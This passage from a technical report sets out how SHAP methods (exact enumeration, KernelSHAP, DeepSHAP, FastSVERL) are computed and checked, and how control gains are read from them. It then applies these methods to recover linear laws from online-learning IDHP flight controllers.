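$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} \phi_i(x, b)$$

Each background state therefore requires a separate calculation of $2^M$ evaluations. An analyst who stores the $N$ resulting values, one per background state, can also estimate the error without further evaluations. If the background states are independent random draws, the standard error of the SHAP value is the standard deviation of these values divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With 200 states, the standard error is about a fourteenth of the standard deviation.

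### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses a second route to the SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee found: they are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. The regression has one switch $z_j$ per input, set to 1 if the input is known and 0 if it is absent:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j z_j$$

The program draws a sample of sets of known inputs and estimates the expected command for each by filling the absent inputs from the background data. It then chooses the coefficients $\phi_j$ so that $g$ comes as close as possible to these commands in weighted squared error. A set with $|z|$ known inputs has the weight

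$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

For six inputs, the weight is 1/6 for sets of one or five, 1/24 for sets of two or four, and 1/36 for sets of three. Very small and very large sets count most because they isolate a single input's effect on the command, by either including only that input or leaving only it out. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the base value and the total to be right.

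With four or six inputs, KernelSHAP can include all the sets in its regression and return the exact Shapley values. Its approximation is useful when there are too many sets to enumerate. The *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* in the documentation of ASSUME, an electricity-market simulator, applies KernelSHAP to an actor with 38 inputs and two outputs. The inputs are mostly price and demand figures for different hours, and the outputs are bid prices for a power plant. The code wraps the actor in a function that takes a table of states and returns a table of commands, then passes this function and the background data to the `shap` library, which returns an array with one SHAP value for each combination of state, input and output.

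Sampling makes the values random, so two runs on the same state can give different results. Software may also add regularisation, a penalty that pulls small coefficients towards zero. This can reduce noise but can also erase an input with a small but real gain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, suspected that the default regularisation was why KernelSHAP gave different results from two other methods on some images. An engineer reading gains from SHAP values should switch regularisation off.

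### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP looks inside the network instead of treating it as a black box. In its simplest form, the Rescale rule, it compares the state $x$ with one background state $b$ at a time:

1. Run the network on both states and record the input $h$ and output $g(h)$ of every neuron.
2. For each neuron, divide the change in output by the change in input, $m = \big(g(h_x) - g(h_b)\big) / (h_x - h_b)$. This is the average slope of the neuron between the two states.
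3. For each path from an input to the command, multiply the weights and slopes along the path. Add up the paths that start at the same input, and multiply the sum by $x_i - b_i$.
4. Average the results over the background states.

Each background state takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of inputs. The shares always add up to the difference in command, because each neuron's average slope multiplied by the change in its input equals the change in its output.

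The third step is approximate because it divides a neuron's change among the inputs as if the neuron were linear. Let the actor be a single neuron with a dead zone, $u = \max(0,\, e + q - 1)$, and compare $e = 2$, $q = 1$ with a background state where both are zero. The neuron's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the average slope is 2/3. DeepSHAP assigns 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 to $e$ and 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 to $q$. The exact SHAP values average the change each input makes over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The command is 1 with $e$ alone, 0 with $q$ alone and 2 with both, so the exact values are 1.5 for $e$ and 0.5 for $q$.

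The gap can be wider with two neurons. The network $u = \max(0, e) - \max(0, e - \ell)$ passes a positive error $e$ to the command, capped at a limit $\ell$ that is also an input. At $e = 3$ and $\ell = 1$, with a background of zero for both inputs, the command is 1.

| Actor | Command | Exact SHAP values | DeepSHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | 2 | $e$: 1.5, $q$: 0.5 | $e$: 1.33, $q$: 0.67 |
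| Limiter | 1 | $e$: 0.5, $\ell$: 0.5 | $e$: 0, $\ell$: 1 |

In both rows, the values in each column add up to the command. For the limiter, DeepSHAP assigns the error a value of zero. This matches the local gain, which is zero because a small change in the error has no effect once the command is at the limit, but it isn't the error's Shapley value.

The RevealCancel rule, a more accurate version of DeepSHAP, separates the inputs that push a neuron up from those that push it down and calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups. In 2019, Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested a modified RevealCancel rule on a neuron that adds four inputs and a constant, and found that its results were much closer to the exact values than the Rescale rule's. But in their 2021 paper they warn that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to satisfy the Shapley conditions, so two networks that compute the same function can receive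 different values.

Older descriptions of DeepSHAP use a single background state, the average of all the inputs, which is correct only for linear models. For example, if the actor is $u = \max(0, e)$ and the background errors are −1 and +1, the average error is 0, which gives a base value of 0, but the average command is 0.5.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 estimation algorithms. It describes methods that work for any model as flexible but with random estimates, and methods built for one type of model as much faster. For a controller with up to about a dozen inputs, exact enumeration is the obvious choice. KernelSHAP suits larger actors when the number of states to explain is moderate. DeepSHAP suits problems with many inputs and many states, as long as the analyst checks some of its values against a more accurate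 method.

### How reliable the values were on simulated robots

The most direct evidence on KernelSHAP for control policies comes from Engelhardt and colleagues, who tested it on a lunar lander and five robots with 8 to 27 inputs. The table extends the lander error figures given earlier to all six tasks. The two error columns, calculated from their fitted curves, show the error with 100 background states as a percentage of a command's standard deviation. The last column comes from their second experiment, on importance and performance.

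| Task | Inputs | Commands | Error, random sampling | Error, clustering | Correlation of importance with return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.2 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.4 | −0.04 |

The errors hardly varied over five repetitions. Clustering helped most on the swimmer, where using ten times as many background states cut the error by a factor of about nine. On the ant, which has 27 inputs, the factor was under three, no better than with random sampling. Clustering took at most tens of seconds, while KernelSHAP took hours to explain 1,000 states on the larger tasks.

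The reference values also came from KernelSHAP, so an error that KernelSHAP makes whatever the background would not appear in these figures. For the two tasks with eight inputs, exact values could have been computed with 256,000 evaluations per state, using all 1,000 background states.

The second experiment tested whether the inputs with large SHAP values also affect the policy's return most. Engelhardt and colleagues defined an input's importance as its average absolute SHAP value, scaled by each command's standard deviation and averaged over the commands. They then fixed one input at a time at its average and ran the policy for 100 episodes. A correlation near −1 between importance and return means that fixing an important input lowers the return more than fixing an unimportant one.

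The relationship was strong for the swimmer and the lander, weaker for three of the robots and absent for the hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily. Hiding any one of the hopper's 11 inputs ruined its performance. When the researchers retrained it without one input, its return was around 3,000 or more in most cases, compared with 3,660 for the original policy. So most of the inputs were not essential to the task, but the original policy depended on them. Hiding an input of low importance sometimes made the other robots fall over too.

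Dropping terms from a recovered law because their SHAP values are small is risky. For a linear law, an input's average absolute SHAP value is the size of its gain times the input's average distance from its mean, so a tracking error that the controller keeps near zero will have a low importance even if its gain is large. Dropping that term removes the feedback that kept the error near zero. Testing terms one at a time isn't enough either, because hiding several inputs together often destroyed the performance even when hiding each one alone seemed harmless.

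They also caution against reading jumps over time as changes in importance. The swimmer's sideways tip velocity had a large positive SHAP value for one of the two rotors until about the tenth time step and a large negative one soon after, when the command to that rotor had also changed sign. Under a fixed gain, the SHAP value changes sign every time the input crosses its average.

### Learning to predict SHAP values

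KernelSHAP estimates the SHAP values from scratch at every state. FastSVERL (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains a network to output the SHAP values of all the inputs at once, so each new explanation takes only one pass through the network.

Training has two stages. The first trains a network to estimate the conditional $v(C)$, as described earlier. The second trains another network to estimate the SHAP values from a complete state. It draws random sets $C$ of known inputs, with probabilities proportional to the KernelSHAP weights, and reduces the squared difference between the sum of the estimated values in $C$ and $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, the best possible network returns the Shapley values. A final correction divides any remainder equally among the inputs to make the total exact.

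Beechey and Şimşek measured the error on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the networks they tested. That threshold is lenient because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, and the quantity explained is often a probability between 0 and 1. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second.

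On versions of the game with 24 to 36 inputs, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. Neither number clearly grew as the game got larger. No exact values exist at this size, so these runs show that training converges but not that the answers are right. In a separate grid-world test, the number of updates grew with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of inputs. The paper doesn't give computing times.

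A variant omits the first network. In place of $v(C)$, it uses the policy's output at one randomly chosen recorded state that has the same values for the known inputs. This halved the total training and matched the accuracy of training on exact $v(C)$. With continuous measurements, though, two recorded states almost never share a value exactly. This problem doesn't arise for marginal values, because any background state can fill in the absent inputs.

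All the experiments used discrete actions, so it is still unknown how well FastSVERL works on an actuator command. It also has no benefit for a four-input actor, since exact values for 1,000 states take only 3.2 million evaluations of a tiny network. The method is more attractive for a large policy that needs explanations continuously. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation network alongside a policy that was still learning. The explanation network's error rose sharply while the policy was improving rapidly if it had one or two updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

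### A procedure for checking the values

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most demanding, and each can catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

1. **Additivity.** Calculate the base value directly from the background data and add the SHAP values. The sum must match the actor's command up to rounding error. A mismatch usually means that the analysis used the wrong output, such as the value before the tanh, or different scaling in two places. A match says nothing about the accuracy of KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, which add up by construction.

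2. **Repeated background draws.** Draw, for example, five separate sets of 200 background states and calculate the SHAP values and slopes with each. The spread shows how many digits of a gain are meaningful. The draws should be random across all the recorded flights, because at 50 steps a second a run of 200 consecutive states covers only four seconds. With KernelSHAP, also repeat the calculation on the same background data with different random seeds, which separates the sampling noise from the effect of the background.

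3. **Exact values on a few states.** Enumerate all the sets for perhaps 20 states and compare the results with the approximation, using the same background data for both. Include states with large errors and commands near the actuator limits, where inputs are most likely to interact. With 17 inputs and a reduced background of 20 states, each comparison takes 2.6 million evaluations, which is still practical for a small network.

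4. **An artificial policy with known gains.** Replace the actor with a law such as $u = 2e + q$ and run the whole analysis unchanged, including the normalisation and the plots. The slopes must come out as 2 and 1, and each marginal SHAP value must equal $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. This exposes swapped columns, a reversed error sign and forgotten scale factors, none of which the additivity check is sure to catch. Since DeepSHAP is exact for linear networks, a second artificial policy should contain an interaction. The dead-zone neuron takes one line of code, and at $e = 2$ and $q = 1$, with a zero background, a correct method returns 1.5 and 0.5.

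## Reading gains from SHAP plots

A dependence plot is a scatter plot of one input's SHAP values against that input's value, with one point for each explained state. If the control law is linear, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the gain. For nonlinear laws, the slope can differ from the gain, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

### Why the slope equals the gain

Let the actor follow the linear law

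$$u = b + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and $c_i$ is the gain on input $x_i$. If only the inputs in a set $C$ are known, the marginal calculation replaces every other input by its background average, so the expected command is

$$v(C) = b + \sum_{j \in C} c_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin C} c_j \bar{x}_j$$

Adding input $i$ to the set changes one term, from $c_i \bar{x}_i$ to $c_i x_i$. The difference is $c_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ whatever else is in $C$, and the Shapley formula averages these identical differences. This gives the formula stated earlier:

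$$\phi_i = c_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) = c_i x_i - c_i \bar{x}_i$$

This is a straight line in $x_i$ with slope $c_i$ and intercept $-c_i \bar{x}_i$. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the same formula for conditional SHAP values, but only for independent inputs.

The constant $b$ is split between the base value and the intercepts of the fitted lines. The base value is $b + \sum_i c_i \bar{x}_i$ and the intercepts sum to $-\sum_i c_i \bar{x}_i$, so adding them gives $b$. For example, let $u = 0.5 + 2e + q$, with background averages of 0 for $e$ and 1 for $q$. The base value is 1.5 and the fitted lines are $2e$ and $q - 1$, so $b$ is 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. Each line must also cross zero at the background average of its input. A line that crosses elsewhere points to a nonlinear law or a mistake in the background data.

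*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) uses this sum to write a control law for a simulated aircraft, but sets the constant to zero. The actor has no bias terms, so it returns zero when all its inputs are zero. Setting the constant to zero is exact only if the law stays linear down to zero. Suppose an actor computes $u = 10\tanh(\alpha/10)$ from the angle of attack $\alpha$, which stays near 8 degrees in flight. The plot is almost straight there, with a slope of 0.56, but the line through those points meets the vertical axis at 2.2 degrees of command, so dropping the constant would shift every command by that amount.

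The derivation also covers curves, as long as the input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. If $u = g(x_i) + h(\text{other inputs})$, then $\phi_i$ is $g(x_i)$ minus the background average of $g$. The plot is therefore $g$ shifted up or down by a constant, and its slope at any point is the local gain. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for models built from decision trees, where the dependence plot of an additive input can be read as that input's effect with the others held fixed.

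### What the shapes suggest

| Shape of the plot | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | A fixed gain | A curve seen over a short range; conditional SHAP values of an input that the actor ignores |
| Curve that flattens at the ends | An actuator limit | Neurons inside the actor that saturate earlier; large errors that occur mainly when the gain is low |
| Flat section around zero error | A dead band, where the controller ignores small errors | Regularisation in KernelSHAP that sets small values to zero |
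| Kink | A gain that changes at a threshold | Two flights under different conditions that cover different ranges of the input |
| Vertical scatter at one input value | A gain that depends on another input | Sampling noise in the SHAP values; a policy whose weights changed during the recording |

Colouring the points by command size helps to diagnose a flattened curve. If the flat part contains commands well below the actuator limit, the limit isn't the cause. A dead band doesn't have to lie at a SHAP value of zero. For example, if $u = \max(0, e)$ and the background errors are −1 and +1, the average command is 0.5, so the flat part of the plot lies at −0.5.

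*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows several of these shapes in one policy, which controls three industrial air compressors. The SHAP values for system pressure fell nearly linearly as pressure rose, and those for the demand forecast rose nearly linearly with the forecast. Those for the compressors' current load levels formed a weak, noisy parabola that peaked at a load of about 0.4. No single gain describes a parabola, and a straight line fitted across the peak could have a slope near zero even though the input affects the command. SHAP was applied to the sum of all the commands, so a slope in these plots is the total for the three compressors, not the gain of any one compressor.

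They also swept the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity while holding the pressure at one of five values. With three compressors, the output rose in jumps, which they attribute to the policy switching on one machine after another. A sweep like this is a good check for a suspected kink because only the forecast changes along the curve.

Vertical scatter needs the most care. If the actor has fixed weights and no memory, and the marginal values are exact, scatter can only come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Without interactions, $\phi_i$ would depend on $x_i$ alone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a model of mortality risk. Many people with the same systolic blood pressure of 180 had different SHAP values because the model treated high blood pressure as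 more serious in younger people. Colouring the points by age revealed the pattern, but it only suggests that age is the interacting input, because another input that varies with age would produce a similar picture.

If the SHAP values come from sampling, the earlier check with new random seeds also helps distinguish noise from an interaction, because only noise makes the points move when the seed changes.

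*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of background light in images from a Hubble Space Telescope camera, treats scatter as a sign that the data do not determine an effect well. Its plots shade the 90th percentile range of the SHAP values, calculated in a moving window, and it counts any line that fits inside this band as compatible with the data. But an actor's response is fully determined at every state, so if its SHAP values are exact, a wide band means instead that the gain varies between states, though not by the amount the band suggests.

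### Why a scheduled gain appears to change by half

Gain scheduling is an interaction between the error and the operating condition. A simple example is the law $u = Ve$, where $V$ is the airspeed and $e$ is the tracking error. A real controller would normally lower its gain as the aircraft speeds up, but using a product keeps the arithmetic simple. In the background data, $V$ averages $V_0$, and $e$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $V$.

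As with the law $u = q\,e$ earlier, the Shapley formula splits the product between its two factors:

$$\phi_e = \frac{V + V_0}{2}\, e, \qquad \phi_V = \frac{V - V_0}{2}\, e$$

With $V_0 = 100$, the slopes at three airspeeds are as follows.

| Airspeed $V$ | True gain on $e$ | Slope of $\phi_e$ against $e$ | Credited to $V$ per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
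| 120 | 120 | 110 | +10 |

The true gain varies by 40, but the slope varies by only 20. On the error plot, the points form one straight line for each airspeed, and the lines all meet at $e = 0$. If the errors have the same spread at every airspeed, a single line fitted through all the points has a slope of 100 and does not show the gain schedule. On the airspeed plot, the points lie equally above and below zero because the errors do, so a fitted line would be flat. An engineer who looked only at the two fitted lines would conclude that the controller has a fixed gain and ignores airspeed.

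The same halving can hide a region where an input has no effect. Suppose a switch $s$ turns error feedback on and off, so that $u = s\,e$, and that it is on in half of the background states. The true gain is 0 with the switch off and 1 with it on, but the SHAP slopes are 0.25 and 0.75, so the controller appears to respond to the error even when the feedback is off. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) describes a similar problem on a standard test function, where the SHAP plots revealed that two inputs interact but did not clearly show that both have little effect when their values are small.

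*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that an input's SHAP value contains all of its own effect, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Suppose the gain on the error is the product of airspeed and air density, which vary independently, and both are 20 per cent above average. The true gain is then 44 per cent above average, but the slope of the error's SHAP plot is only 21 per cent above.

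Equal shares are a sensible way to divide credit. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) asked 34 people to divide a rise in disease risk from 20 to 80 between a fever and a cough, when the high risk required both. An equal split was the most popular answer. A gain, however, must include the whole interaction, because the other inputs stay fixed.

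### Recovering the full gain

One repair is to calculate SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee define in the same paper. For inputs $i$ and $j$ out of $M$,

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(M - |C| - 2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\, \big[ v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C) \big]$$

The bracket measures how much the effect of $i$ changes when $j$ becomes known. The factor of 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally, so $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$ are the two halves. What remains of the SHAP value after subtracting an input's halves is its main effect:

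$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

For $u = Ve$, the expected command is $V_0 e$ if only the error is known, and zero if only the airspeed or neither input is known. The bracket is therefore $Ve - V_0 e$, each half is $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V_0)e$, and the main effect of the error is $V_0 e$. At $V = 120$ the main effect has a slope of 100 and each half a slope of 10. The SHAP value includes only one of the halves, which is why its slope is 110. Adding the other half gives the true gain of 120. In general, the quantity to plot against the input is

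$$\Phi_{ii} + 2 \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

This is exact when inputs interact only in pairs. It recovers five sixths of an interaction among three inputs, which is usually close enough. In the example with airspeed and density, it gives a gain 43.3 per cent above average, and the true figure is 44 per cent.

The fast algorithm in the 2018 paper works only for decision trees. This hardly matters for a small neural network, because the interaction formula uses the same averages $v(C)$ as ordinary SHAP values. An analyst who has already computed these averages for every set $C$ can calculate the interaction values without running the actor again.

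The other fix is to use a separate background set for each operating condition. To find the gain at an airspeed of 120, we can use only the recorded states between 115 and 125, both as background data and as the states to explain. If their airspeeds average 120, the slopes range from 117.5 to 122.5, and a fitted line has a slope of about 120. Repeating this for other bands gives the schedule as a table of gains against airspeed. The background data must be restricted along with the states to explain, because with the original background data the slope at 120 would still be 110.

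Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a function whose gain on one input is +3 when another input is positive and −3 when it is negative. They trained a small neural network on 500 samples of this function. The average effect of the first input was nearly flat, as if the input had no effect, and the SHAP values had slopes of about half the true size. Their algorithm, GADGET, looks for the operating conditions automatically. It tries many split points on each candidate input, keeps the one that leaves the least variation around the fitted curves, and repeats the search within each part. In this example, it found the right input and split it almost exactly at zero. They recommend recalculating the SHAP values after every split. Skipping this is faster but makes GADGET less likely to detect interactions among three or more inputs.

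Narrow bands have two drawbacks. Each contains fewer states, and the scheduling input hardly varies within a band, so its own effect becomes part of the base value. If the law were $u = Ve + 0.1V$, the base value would be 8 in a band around an airspeed of 80 and 12 in a band around 120, provided that the error averages zero in both. Dividing the difference of 4 by the 40-unit difference in airspeed recovers the gain of 0.1. An engineer should therefore record the base value and the intercepts for each band along with the slopes.

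### A controller that saturates

An actuator limit also makes inputs interact, because anything that pushes the command towards the limit reduces the gain on everything else. Take the law

$$u = \tanh(2e + q)$$

with 21 background states: seven errors from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, each combined with a pitch rate $q$ of −1, 0 and 1. The table compares the true local gain on the error, $2(1 - u^2)$, with the slope of the exact marginal SHAP value when $e$ changes slightly and $q$ stays fixed.

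| $e$ | $q$ | Command | Local gain on $e$ | Slope of $\phi_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The slope is too small near zero and too large near the limit because it averages the gain at the actual pitch rate with the mean gain over all the pitch rates in the background data. At $e = 0$, the gain is 2 for $q = 0$ and 0.84 for $q = \pm 1$, which gives a mean of 1.23. The slope at $q = 0$ is therefore (2 + 1.23)/2 = 1.61.

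A straight line fitted to all 21 points does much worse. Its slope is 0.76, which is wrong at both ends. For an error of 0.1 with no pitch rate, the actor commands 0.20 but the line gives 0.08, so the recovered law would correct small errors less than half as strongly as the actor.

If the tanh is the last step in the actor, analysing the value before it, as suggested earlier, gives slopes of exactly 2 and 1. This doesn't help if the saturation happens in the hidden neurons, but the engineer can then limit both the background data and the explained states to small errors and pitch rates. With both inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, every slope for the error lies between 1.83 and 2, and the plot looks straight. The resulting law is good near zero but fails outside that range. At $e = 1.5$ and $q = 0$, a gain of 2 gives a command of 3, while the actor cannot exceed 1.

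### Importance is not gain

Many studies rank inputs by their mean absolute SHAP value and call the result importance. For a linear law, this value is the size of the gain multiplied by the input's average distance from its mean. Suppose the law is $u = 5e + 0.5q$, and good tracking keeps the error $e$ within an average of 0.05 of its mean while the pitch rate $q$ moves by an average of 4. The mean absolute SHAP values are then 0.25 for the error and 2 for the pitch rate, so the pitch rate ranks higher even though its gain is a tenth as large.

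| Input | Gain | Average distance from mean | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| $q$ | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The pitch rate has a tenth of the gain but eight times the importance. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the size of each gain, but not its sign. This works only because the law is linear. Measuring the error in radians instead of degrees makes its gain 57 times larger but doesn't change its importance.

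The terminology is also confusing. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "importance" only for the weight in a linear model and calls the Shapley value "influence". In its example, a university course's weight is its number of credits, which is the same for every student. The course's influence also depends on the student's result, so even a course with many credits has no influence for a student whose result equals the average.

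Bezold and colleagues ranked the inputs to their compressor policy by mean absolute SHAP value and by mean absolute gradient, which is an average of local gains. The rankings mostly agreed, with pressure first. In a version with three compressors and three forecast values, however, SHAP ranked one compressor's load above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked that forecast value above all the compressor loads. Bezold and colleagues think interactions probably explain why the loads and forecasts overlap in the SHAP ranking. The order could also reverse if some inputs moved farther than others, or if the policy's response contained a step, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere but still contributes to the SHAP values.

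A mean also hides inputs with rare but large effects. Suppose a stall-protection input adds 10 degrees of elevator in 1 per cent of the recorded states and nothing in the rest. Its SHAP value is 9.9 when it acts and −0.1 otherwise, so its mean absolute value is only 0.2 degrees. An ordinary input with a gain of 0.1 that moves by an average of 5 degrees has a mean absolute value of 0.5 degrees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues recommend a summary plot, which replaces each input's bar with one dot per state. The stall protection would then appear as a few isolated dots far from zero.

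## Recovering the law of a controller that keeps learning

SHAP explains one function at a time, so the actor's weights have to stay the same while the software runs it on different combinations of inputs. A policy that stopped learning before the flight meets this condition, but the controller that van Zijl studied adjusts its weights 50 times a second in the air, so it can respond differently to the same state at the start and end of a flight. Van Zijl therefore looked for stretches of flight in which the weights hardly changed and recovered a linear law from each. The averages of these laws then controlled the simulated aircraft without the network.

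### Incremental dual heuristic programming

The controller learns through incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP). Van Zijl adapted the algorithm from the version in *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* (Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen, 2020). It needs no prior model of the aircraft and no offline training. A local model of the aircraft, a critic and the actor all learn together during the flight.

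The local model predicts the next change in the state from the latest changes in the state and the command:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\, \Delta x_t + G\, \Delta u_t$$

The matrix $F$ describes how a change in the state affects the next state, and $G$ describes how a change in the command affects it. For example, if an extra 0.1 degrees of elevator lowers the next pitch rate by 0.02 degrees per second, the corresponding entry of $G$ is −0.2. A running regression updates both matrices at every step and gives older measurements less weight. The model only has to be accurate for small changes around the current flight condition, so the method needs fast sampling and an aircraft whose behaviour changes slowly.

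The critic estimates $\lambda$, the derivatives of the return with respect to each state. The actor's weights $w$ then change by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \left[ \frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}} + \gamma\, \lambda_{t+1} \right] G\, \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor is the effect of each weight on the command, $G$ is the effect of the command on the next state, and the bracket is the effect of the next state on the return. Multiplied together, they give the effect of each weight on the return. Van Zijl prints the formula with a minus sign, which suits a cost, but with the rewards defined as negative squared errors it would make the tracking worse. The derivation by Heyer and colleagues gives the plus sign.

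For the pitch-rate controller, the derivative of the reward with respect to the pitch rate is $-2e$, where $e$ is the measured pitch rate minus the reference. A lasting error therefore keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

Heyer and colleagues also use a second, slowly changing copy of the critic to make learning more stable. Van Zijl's equations do not include it.

Van Zijl trained two controllers. The first, the four-input pitch-rate controller described earlier, moves the elevator. The second moves the ailerons and the rudder, the surface that turns the nose left or right. Its six inputs are the roll rate $p$, the yaw rate $r$, the roll angle $\varphi$, the sideslip angle $\beta$ (the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air) and the errors in roll rate and sideslip. Conventional PID loops around the two controllers supply the pitch-rate and roll-rate references.

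Each actor has one hidden layer of ten tanh neurons and a tanh output scaled to the actuator limits. The neurons have no biases, so an actor commands exactly the trim setting when all its inputs are zero.

The reference for sideslip is always zero, so two of the six inputs, the sideslip and its error, are the same number. Gradient steps change the first-layer weights on both inputs by the same amount. Any difference between their gains therefore comes from the random starting weights, and only the sum of the gains has a physical meaning.

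### Training and one explained command

The elevator controller trained for 60 seconds on a sinusoidal pitch-rate reference with an amplitude of 5 degrees per second and a frequency of 0.2 Hz. The aileron and rudder controller trained for 150 seconds on a similar roll-rate reference at 0.1 Hz while keeping the sideslip near zero. During each run, the other controller's surfaces stayed at trim. At the start, van Zijl added an oscillation to the elevator and aileron commands so that the local model had movements to learn from. The oscillation began at 1 degree and decayed with a time constant of 5 seconds.

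Both controllers followed their rate references after about 15 seconds. The sideslip took about 90 seconds to come down because the rudder acts on it less directly than the other surfaces act on pitch and roll. Van Zijl judged that the actor weights had settled after about 40 seconds and used the last 20 seconds of each run for the first SHAP analysis. For the elevator, this gave 1,000 states, of which 200 chosen at random served as background data for DeepSHAP.

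This analysis produced the breakdown of the command at 57.24 seconds given in the first part of the report. Van Zijl gives the base value as 0.184 degrees in the figure but 0.181 in the text. Only 0.184 passes the additivity check, because 0.181 gives a total of −0.027 degrees instead of −0.024. The contribution of the pitch rate is also inconsistent, at −0.4755 in the figure but 0.4833 in the text.

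Over the 20 seconds, the pitch rate and the pitch angle had much larger SHAP values than the angle of attack and the tracking error. This is weak evidence about the gain on the error, because the controller was tracking well and the error hardly changed.

### Constant weight segment detection

The controller's weights do not settle permanently during flight. Van Zijl finds usable stretches with constant weight segment detection, which runs after the flight on a recording of every weight at every step.

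1. Set a threshold for how far a weight may move. It is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the gap between the largest and smallest values that any weight takes during the flight: $\Delta w_{max} = \epsilon\,(\max w - \min w)$.
2. Place a border at the first step and store the weights at that moment.
3. Move forward through the recording. When any weight differs from its stored value by more than the threshold, or when the time since the last border exceeds a maximum length $S_{max}$, place a new border and store the current weights.
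4. Keep the segments between borders that are longer than a minimum length $S_{min}$ and discard the rest.
5. For each remaining segment, freeze the actor with the weights it had at the middle of the segment, and calculate SHAP values for the states recorded in that segment.

Sample coverage is the share of the flight that the remaining segments contain, $\sum_s L_s / N$, where $L_s$ is the length of segment $s$ and $N$ is the number of recorded steps.

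A smaller $\epsilon$ keeps the frozen actor closer to the real one but produces more and shorter segments, which are harder to summarise. Within a segment, the frozen weights can be off by up to twice the threshold, for example if a weight is above its starting value by the full threshold at the middle of the segment and below it by the same amount at the end.

These steps are a better guide to the method than the pseudocode in the thesis, which has two errors. It subtracts the stored weight from the current one without taking the absolute value, so a falling weight never triggers a border. It also never updates the stored weights or the time of the last border, so once a weight has risen past the threshold, every later step becomes a border until the weight falls back. The minimum-length rule then removes the resulting one-step segments.

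The program that produced the results must have reset these values. In one test, van Zijl set both the minimum and the maximum length to 20 steps and obtained 640 segments covering 99.56 per cent of a flight of 13,500 steps. A border appears only when more than 20 steps have passed, so each segment has 21 steps, and 640 segments cover 13,440 steps, which is 99.56 per cent of the flight. This count doesn't show whether the program took the absolute value, but van Zijl's description of the method implies that it did.

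### The recovered laws

The test flight started at an altitude of 2,000 metres, lasted 270 seconds and included a climb, a descent and several turns. Both controllers began with their trained weights and kept learning. Van Zijl set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 by trial and error and required each segment to last more than 200 steps (four seconds), with no maximum length.

The method found eight segments covering 77 per cent of the flight for the elevator controller, and 16 segments covering 68 per cent for the aileron and rudder controller. It left out about 61 seconds for the first and 85 seconds for the second. The weights changed fastest in the omitted parts, so the recovered laws describe the controllers when they were adapting least.

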